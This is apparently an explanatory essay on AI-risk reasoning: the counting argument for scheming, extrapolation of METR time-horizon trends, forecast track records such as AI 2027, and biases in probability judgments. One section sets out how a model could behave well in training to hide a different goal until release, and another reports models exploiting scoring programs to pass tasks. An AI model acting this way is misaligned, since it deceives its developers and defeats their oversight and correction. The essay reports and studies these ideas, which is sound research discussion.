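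In *Anchor weights for ML* he gives each anchor a weight: 4 for current systems, 3 for complex systems such as economies and ecosystems, 2 for thought experiments and 0.3 for humans. He would accept someone else reversing the two-to-one ratio between current systems and thought experiments, but he considers five to one indefensible in either direction. He says that if he can't strongly rule out a hypothesis from one of the three main anchors after an hour's thought, there is at least a 30% chance that the other two will eventually support it. These numbers are his own judgment and do not measure how well thought experiments have performed.

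Steinhardt's biggest disagreement with the Philosophy approach is that he thinks findings about current systems generalize surprisingly far. In 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs with tiny alterations that make a network give the wrong answer. Methods for building and training networks have since changed a great deal, but as far as he knew in 2022, every network still had the weakness and the best partial remedy was still the same. In biology, a group of researchers chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues thought viruses were too simple for them to learn much about complex organisms that way. Their work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, which became the foundation of genetic engineering.

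A reader replied that those biologists already knew a good deal about the complex organisms they hoped to explain. Alien scientists who had only seen bacteria might conclude that intelligent life on Earth reproduces by splitting in two. People studying today's AI to learn about superintelligence are arguably more like the aliens. Steinhardt accepts one such limit, that people could not rely on their measurements of a system much smarter than them if it were already deceiving them. He therefore wants researchers to use the evidence earlier, to avoid training such a system.

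### When evidence would come too late

Defenders of hypothetical scenarios argue that people have to reason about unrecoverable events in advance. People usually learn about the dangers of a technology from accidents. After a bridge collapses, for example, engineers study the wreckage and build the next one differently. But nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, and after a permanent loss of control, people could no longer act on what they had learned. Anyone who won't take such an event seriously until it happens is waiting for evidence that would come too late to use.

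Steinhardt illustrates the problem in *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022) with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built from uranium in an abandoned football stadium in Chicago. A pile 56 layers high would do nothing, but with a 57th layer and nobody controlling it, the pile would consume itself within two hours and kill everyone nearby. Trial and error would have been a terrible way to find this threshold, but Fermi knew where it was because he had a theory of the reaction and measured the pile carefully as it grew. He also had cadmium rods to absorb neutrons, and he ran the reactor at half a watt for several minutes before shutting it down.

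People need predictions because some disasters can't be reversed, but that isn't a reason to believe any particular prediction. Anyone can invent an unrecoverable disaster and say that proof would come too late. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, accept that the two writers need not produce an actual hostile superintelligence, but ask that their prediction follow from a theory supported by evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* shares Khlaaf's objection that such claims can't be disproved, and adds that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution.

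Fermi met the critics' standard, but Steinhardt concedes that AI researchers don't, because they lack Fermi's understanding of the danger and his ability to monitor it continuously. Steinhardt proposes combining thought experiments with carefully chosen tests on existing systems. This is a reasonable answer to both sides, because a theory about an unrecoverable failure usually has implications for smaller, recoverable ones, which researchers can check first.

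### Why write a whole story

Kokotajlo and his colleagues made *AI 2027* concrete and quantitative because they found that claims about the future were often frustratingly vague, though they knew they would depict only one of many possible futures. Someone can claim that AI will soon speed up AI research without saying exactly when or by how much. A scenario writer has to decide both, as well as how the company's managers and the government respond. Each decision exposes an assumption that readers can check or dispute. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he hopes many other people will write their own scenarios. Comparing them would make it easier to see which assumptions lead to disaster.

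Lifland also told AXRP that a story reaches more people. Readers are more likely to finish it, and the subject feels "more pressing or real" than in an abstract argument. That helps a warning spread, but it isn't evidence that the warning is true.

### A test case: the counting argument

The argument that AI systems will probably learn to deceive their developers is a good test of this kind of reasoning, because it reached a strong conclusion from very little data and critics have examined it closely. It concerns the possibility Grace raised, that a model might behave well during training in order to pursue other goals later, which researchers call deceptive alignment or scheming. This is narrower than dishonesty. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) gives the example of a language model that could write code correctly but reproduces a common human bug, which is dishonest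 in a sense but involves no plan to pursue other goals later.

Steinhardt explains how a model could plan to hide its goal until it is released. Suppose developers score a model's actions by a measure R, but the model is a perfect optimizer of a different measure, r, which gives future results almost as much weight as present ones. If the model maximized r during training, training would change it so that it pursued r less. If it instead maximized R throughout training, there would be nothing to correct, and the developers would release it with r intact. It could then pursue r freely.

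He found this "pretty crazy and implausible" when he first heard it. On reflection, he decided that his intuition came mostly from the models of the day, which were bad at long-term planning and at understanding their own training, and that both abilities could emerge. He kept other doubts, because a model might learn what its developers want before it is clever enough to deceive them, and because he, like Grace, thinks that most agents are not maximizers. The story therefore shows how deception could happen, but not that it is likely.

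The counting argument tries to supply the likelihood. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses two versions. Both concern a capable model that understands it is in training and scores well because it is pursuing some goal. The strict version goes as follows:

1. A model that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal, close to what its trainers reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well during training helps it to survive and pursue that goal later.
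3. More of the possible models that score well are therefore schemers.
4. Without a reason to expect otherwise, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith relies on a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He argues only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He calls this argument "unprincipled and informal".

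Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits, which everyone knows is false. A network that overfits does well on its training examples and fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalize, because a network that generalizes has to give particular answers to new problems, whereas one that overfits can answer them in almost any way.

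They work this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has more than 430 million digits. The network saw only 992 problems in training. Ruling out every assignment that gets any of those wrong shortens the number by only about 4,300 digits. Almost none of the remaining assignments would get even half of the other problems right, yet networks trained this way do learn to add.

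Bad networks can be built. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new examples. These networks' internal settings were often close to those of a good network. Ordinary training produced none of them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat outcomes as equally likely when they have no reason to favor any of them. The rule works for dice because manufacturers make each face equally likely to come up. Elsewhere the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then a random straight line from one point on the circle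 to another. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is one in three if they pick its two ends at random, one in two if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and one in four if they pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method of choosing, and for AI systems that method is training.

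### The replies

Hubinger answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's internal parameters, because training selects among those settings, and many more of them correspond to a simple rule than to a complicated one. Someone who counts settings would therefore correctly expect networks to generalize. A reader asked what the counting contributes, since the result seems to depend entirely on which rules are simple. Hubinger claimed only that his formal version of the argument prevents mistakes like the one he saw in the essay, not that it was strong evidence of deception.

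In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that training will correct a network with the wrong rule for addition, because the network will eventually get a training problem wrong. Training won't correct a competent schemer in this way, because it gives the right answer to every training problem, whatever its goal. The same discussion includes an experiment with a video game in which an agent had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right and ignore it. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training games fixed this. The result is encouraging about ordinary mistakes, but a schemer would have collected the coin wherever it was. Byrnes added that the counting argument offers negligible evidence if models are incapable of this sort of scheming.

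Carlsmith replied with a story about a man who eats out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing about his tastes, most people would think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. They then learn that he went golfing the week before, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have led them to the wrong guess about his leisure, but it is not obvious that they should change their minds about the restaurant without evidence about his taste in food. Carlsmith likewise thinks the useful question is whether training actively disfavors schemers. If researchers could show that it does, he would give counting arguments much less attention.

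Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of this sort. They say that modern networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. This is less reassuring about newer models that write out their reasoning over many steps, although people can at least read what those models write. Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI system has a separate internal goal for anyone to count, and think that talk of goals merely summarizes its behavior. Carlsmith answers that people book flights to New York because they want to go there, and that an AI system with goals of that ordinary kind would be goal-directed enough to worry about.

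### What survives

The strict argument fails because a larger number of possible schemers makes a schemer likely only if training picks among the possibilities roughly at random, and the evidence on generalization shows that it doesn't. The hazy version keeps some force. *Counting arguments in AI safety* grants that counting provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how developers train these systems. It compares this to counting the possible animals at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of them would have legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. Researchers don't know whether training produces trustworthy goals as readily.

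Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less. This goes too far in the other direction, since their other evidence against scheming is suggestive rather than decisive. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* also reaches a low figure, but it too relies on argument rather than observations of how often trained models scheme.

The thought experiment about deception works better than the attempt to count. Suppose a company says its model is safe because it behaved well in a million tests. The imagined schemer would also have passed them, so the company's argument has a gap. To close it, the company needs another premise, for example that the model cannot tell a test from real use, or that inspecting its internal workings would reveal a hidden goal. Finding the gap requires no data, and the gap would exist even if no model had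 ever schemed.

But thinking about that case can't show whether one model in ten would scheme or one in a million. Estimating that frequency takes evidence from real training, including later experiments in which researchers have looked for deception directly. Steinhardt uses the thought experiment mainly to decide where to look. He expects "something kind of like the story" rather than deceptive alignment exactly as described. The thought experiment made him more interested in checking how a model reaches its answers as well as whether they are right, and in whether larger models behave less reliably in unfamiliar situations. The evidence he had in 2022 suggested that larger models behaved more reliably.

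## The case for extrapolating observed capability trends

Some people who worry about AI base their case on observed trends rather than on scenarios about paperclip maximizers or scheming AIs. They point out that AI systems have grown more capable at a fairly regular rate for years, and they expect this to continue for a while. Similarly, if a town has grown by 2% a year for a decade, the council builds schools for a larger town without having to imagine the families who will move there.

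The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the best-known chart of AI progress with Moore's Law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, saw that the density of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals and predicted that this would continue. The pattern held for more than 50 years, and he didn't have to describe the factories that would make it possible.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic who writes as Mouthy Infidel and argues that several measures of AI capability "show rapid, exponential growth in recent years", and that extending them suggests very advanced AI is close. Hanania disagrees and prefers to judge by the markets.

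*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the length of the tasks AI models can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. If the trend holds, in 2026 models could complete tasks that take a person days, and in 2027 they could complete tasks that take weeks. Anthropic also describes a test in which it gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to speed up the code. In May 2025 its best model made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

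Nordmann accused other writers of treating hypotheticals as fact. Anthropic keeps its claim conditional, and readers can check whether the condition is being met. But in this argument Anthropic forecasts only what AI will be able to do, not whether it will cause harm.

The argument also appeals to people who write scenarios. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called the trend in task length flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate programming. Such forecasts therefore depend heavily on how well task length is measured.

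### How METR measures a time horizon

The measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert would need to do the work.

METR starts with three collections of software tasks, described in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The easiest has 66 small pieces of a developer's work that each take a person one to 30 seconds. Another has harder programming problems, and the most difficult has machine learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

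Skilled people then attempt the tasks, and METR uses the time they need as a measure of difficulty. This puts very different tasks on one scale by assuming that an hour-long task is harder than a one-minute task. Each model tries each task about eight times, and software checks whether it succeeded.

Next, METR fits a curve to the model's success rates. In simplified form, the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (T / H)^b)

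P is the model's chance of completing a task, and T is the time a person needs for it. H is the model's 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, P is one half, whatever the value of b. If H is 16 hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. METR finds the values of H and b that best match each model's results.

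Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling looks like a straight line. Lee (2026) lists some of the results in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

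These figures are easy to misread because the hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish such a task much faster than a person, or fail at it within minutes. Anthropic's own essay encourages this misreading by saying that its Mythos Preview model "could work for" at least 16 hours. The figure also applies only to software tasks like METR's, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of all jobs that take people 12 hours.

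### Projecting one year ahead

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its future value is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the starting horizon, t is the elapsed time, and d is the doubling time. The horizon is twice as long after one doubling time and four times as long after two.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on which models the trend is fitted to: 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. At 131 days, the horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year, so it grows by a factor of about 6.9 and reaches 83 hours in February 2027, or about two 40-hour working weeks. The 89-day doubling time gives 206 hours (about five working weeks), and the 196-day doubling time gives 44 hours (just over one).

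The starting value is also uncertain. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The table shows the results of the same formula for both ends of that range.

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 86 hours | 206 hours | 1,133 hours |
| 131 days | 34 hours | 83 hours | 455 hours |
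| 196 days | 18 hours | 44 hours | 240 hours |

The calculation uses a corrected 12-hour value but doubling times from January, which predate the correction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that fixing a curve-fitting mistake in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. This should make the corrected trend less steep, but the effect is small, since a 20% cut is about a third of one doubling.

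Choosing the doubling time matters more, and it is similar to choosing a reference class. The whole series includes early models that developers built in quite different ways. The trend since 2024 describes current methods better, but it covers only two years and might be a temporary spurt. The data don't show which period 2027 will resemble more.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) adds a reason for caution about the steepest trend. It re-analyzes the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

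Models crossed that easy stretch in 2024. By Anthropic's figures, the horizon was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. It doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. Some of the fast growth since 2024 probably reflects the easy stretch rather than unusually rapid progress. However, the horizon still doubled about every four months in the second year, after models had passed the easy stretch. The 131-day forecast therefore looks more reasonable than the 89-day one.

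### A second measure

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index offers a partial check on METR's results because it does not use human working time as its scale.

The best score on the index has risen in a fairly straight line, by about 14 points a year since September 2024 according to Epoch's September 2026 estimate. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. By that rule, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, almost exactly METR's middle figure.

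The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The five-point rule comes from models that METR had already tested, so it was bound to roughly reproduce METR's trend. The index's steady rise is still useful evidence that progress continued after METR began to run out of hard tasks. But both measures depend mostly on problems with clear answers, so both could overstate progress on other work.

### What the tests leave out

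METR has few tasks long enough to test today's best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged collection "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already solve most of it. Of the 31 tasks that take more than eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. A test can find a model's limit only if the model fails some of the problems, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Lee quotes METR's David Rein warning that the noise in the result is extreme.

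This is a serious objection to quoting 12 hours as a precise value. It matters less for the long-run trend, which is based on many models over several years and would hold even with a large error in the latest point. But it means the chart could fail to show a recent speedup or slowdown.

Another common complaint is that a 50% success rate is too low, since few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. METR also publishes horizons at 80%, which are much shorter. Naam puts Mythos Preview's at 4 hours, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard delays the date at which models reach a given task length without changing the slope. Nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon well, because that would take hundreds of varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty.

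Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on the job. If someone can easily check the result and try again, four independent attempts will produce at least one success 94% of the time. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a model that misinterprets a problem once tends to do so again. For work that nobody can check, or where one error has very serious consequences, even 80% is poor.

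Cheating complicates the count further, because a model can sometimes get a passing mark by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such attempts, and METR did not consider the figures robust. The choice of scoring rule can therefore change the result by about four and a half doublings, which is a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

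In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will transform the economy or threaten humanity. The tasks must have solutions that a computer can mark, which rules out much work that calls for judgment. They don't involve working or competing with others, seldom require a model to economize on a limited resource, and rarely penalize mistakes. Witkin also says that METR timed a very small sample of people, biased towards its own circle. METR itself listed the differences between its tasks and real ones.

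METR has looked for the same pattern in other domains. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in scientific questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, with doubling times of two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the domains. This addresses the concern that METR happened to choose an unusual set of programming tasks, but most of these other tests also have answers that a computer can check.

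Naam has the best evidence that AI performs differently on tests and at real work, drawn from data OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI succeeds at their internal tasks. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The task lengths estimated from the Epoch index and METR's scale were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

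Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers. An expert who already knows the project might be as much as ten times faster, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. If the gap stayed constant, even a factor of 33 would delay the forecast by only about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling.

Naam's more important finding is that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the task length at OpenAI rose much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. People may hand over messier work as they come to trust the models, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were improving. Sorting the tasks by length only partly corrects for this. But four months of data from one company can't show that this happened. Anyone who forecasts from test scores alone now has to explain the difference.

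METR has started to test messier work too. On November 20 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

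Anthropic thinks AI models may develop judgment later than other skills. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had gone down a wrong path, and asked its Claude models what they would have done next. In November 2025 its best model gave a better suggestion than the person 51% of the time, and by April 2026 a newer model did so 64% of the time. Anthropic chose only moments when the person's decision left room for improvement, and another copy of Claude judged the answers, so the result shows that the models improved but not that Claude has better judgment than a researcher.

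### Costs and diminishing returns

Even a perfectly measured trend can end. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that if companies lengthen the horizon partly by paying for much more computation on each attempt, AI may be able to do long tasks before it is worth the cost of using it for them. Practical benefits would then lag behind the measured trend.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's proposed "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail.

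Six AI models then started from an already highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The best agents were competitive with people only on small budgets, though earlier models had made no real progress only a short time before. The cost of the human work is very uncertain, and this is only one contest. The result supports Ord's point that time horizons leave out cost, but it does not show that cost will soon stop progress.

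David Thorstad makes a broader objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He thinks the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people depends on implausible assumptions about growth. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more effort. Moore's Law is one of his examples. Chips kept improving for decades only because the industry put more and more researchers to work on them.

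Defenders of extrapolation can answer that the existing trend already includes this effect. Ideas in AI have presumably been getting harder to find all along, and companies have made up for it with more money, staff and computing power. The forecast depends on whether they can keep increasing those inputs. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies have been expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from a small base and will soon be spending a large share of their computing budget on it. Anthropic also accepts that its exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which flatten, either because chips and electricity run short or because good research judgment can't come from larger models alone. It considers a stall unlikely because none of its measurements has started to flatten, but this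 is weak evidence, since the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential.

AI models could do more of the research that improves AI, so the total research effort could grow even if the number of human researchers doesn't. The diminishing returns Thorstad describes would then have to outweigh the models' extra work.

In November 2026, after its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps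 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the trend is getting steeper, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. When METR included models from all companies, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic may simply have been catching up, as Naam suspects. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change.

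METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the visit and isn't confident in this conclusion. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

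Extrapolating from early 2025 seems to have underestimated the following year's progress. Anthropic puts the longest horizon at that time at about an hour and a half, and METR then believed that horizons doubled every seven months. That rate would have predicted about five hours for early 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with five hours at the bottom of its confidence interval. The comparison is rough because METR changed its task collection in between. A four-month doubling time would have been right, but people settled on that figure only after seeing many of the later results.

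*AI 2027* made more ambitious predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, graded them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February 2026 they found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75% based on a preliminary analysis. A year of the scenario takes about 18 months at the first rate and 16 at the second.

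The individual results behind the overall figure differ considerably. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model had reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, by contrast, came to about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI's help to AI researchers was also behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters decided they had overestimated it from the start.

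The time horizon is hard to grade because the authors' original graph contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as that graph predicted, but 104% as fast as a central run of the underlying model predicted. The authors also chose the averaging method, and other methods give results between 58% and 84%. Outside judges might have been less generous about the qualitative predictions, most of which the authors considered on pace. But they did make numerical predictions that could be proved wrong, and by that measure the forecast was too fast, though by much less than critics who dismissed it as fiction might have expected.

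Other forecasters have expected too little. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In a separate survey about 2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, above the actual 81%, but only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, had moved their dates for general AI later. People can underestimate test scores and still expect general AI too early, because a high score is easier to reach than the ability to do nearly everything.

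The AI Futures Project has also changed its dates several times. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. By "automated coder" he means AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. He moved the date partly because he had shortened his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In August the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that extrapolating time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the doublings should speed up.

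METR's report from Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, putting the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human AI researchers sometime in 2027.

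They estimated this date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgment gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, which they restricted to cases that match METR's finding, gives February 2027.

These results agree, but they are less independent than they seem. Most of the methods assume that what happened at one company over about a year will continue, and the biggest reason for the revision was a report whose main evidence is secret. METR considered some of the employees' estimates very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into answering informal polls. The failure in August shows that the group will admit a mistake quickly. But its model gave a probability under 4% to what the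 group now believes has happened, so its forecasts for the following year should not inspire much confidence.

Some people who share the group's worries think it has gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of such an AI researcher arriving in 2027 at a little under 50%. He points out that small changes in an exponential rate can move a predicted date a long way. He had also seen less reason for surprise than others did, noting in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already been describing much the same pace.

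All these dates also rest on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Moore's Law lasted because companies kept choosing to invest in better chips, and AI progress also depends on what companies and governments decide. Lifland and colleagues state this assumption openly, and they published their forecast partly to encourage a slowdown, starting with an industry-wide pause and followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, the predicted systems won't arrive on time, and the missed date will be weak evidence that the extrapolation was unsound.

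## Whether estimates of the risk are inflated

Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of human extinction against results the way they can check a forecast of next year's AI capabilities, so a bias in such estimates could last for decades. Critics suspect that vivid stories bias these estimates upward. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how stories and imagination affect judgments of probability, mostly using topics unrelated to AI.

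### What stories do to probabilities

Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. People who judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professionals on this at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 and published the results the next year. Most of the 115 participants were analysts, and many had used scenarios in their jobs. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high.

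Students made the same mistake by a smaller margin. They gave a 2.2% probability to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. Tversky and Kahneman thought people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. An invasion of Poland would make a diplomatic break believable, and people forget to allow for the chance that the invasion never happens. A reader of *AI 2027* can make the same mistake, because each event in it makes the next one believable.

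Yudkowsky used this result to criticize futurists long before he became known for predicting extinction. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asked readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to a prediction.

One online commenter defended the forecasters in the Polish experiment, arguing that those asked only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland, while the longer question reminded the others of a real way for relations to break down. If so, the first group's average of 0.14% was too low. The two averages still can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was closer to the truth. An AI scenario might likewise mislead its readers or point out something they had overlooked.

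The error also depends on how the question is worded. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute point by point in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had seen some of this themselves when they asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. The second figure can't be larger, yet 65% of the students made it larger. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this error. A reader of an AI scenario could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI takes over, and in how many of those it happens the way the story describes.

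Imagining an event may make it seem more likely, even without a chain of causes. Carroll's (1978) *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others Gerald Ford. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory. Carroll found much the same when students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. He attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely if it comes to mind easily. OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic* describes this kind of effect even with events that obviously don't exist.

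But imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues had students imagine catching an invented disease. Compared with just reading about the symptoms, imagining them made the disease seem more likely when they were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were obscure, such as an inflamed liver. Most people would find a takeover by a superintelligence hard to picture, and Coxon had trouble describing one. Trying to imagine it may therefore lower some readers' estimates of the risk.

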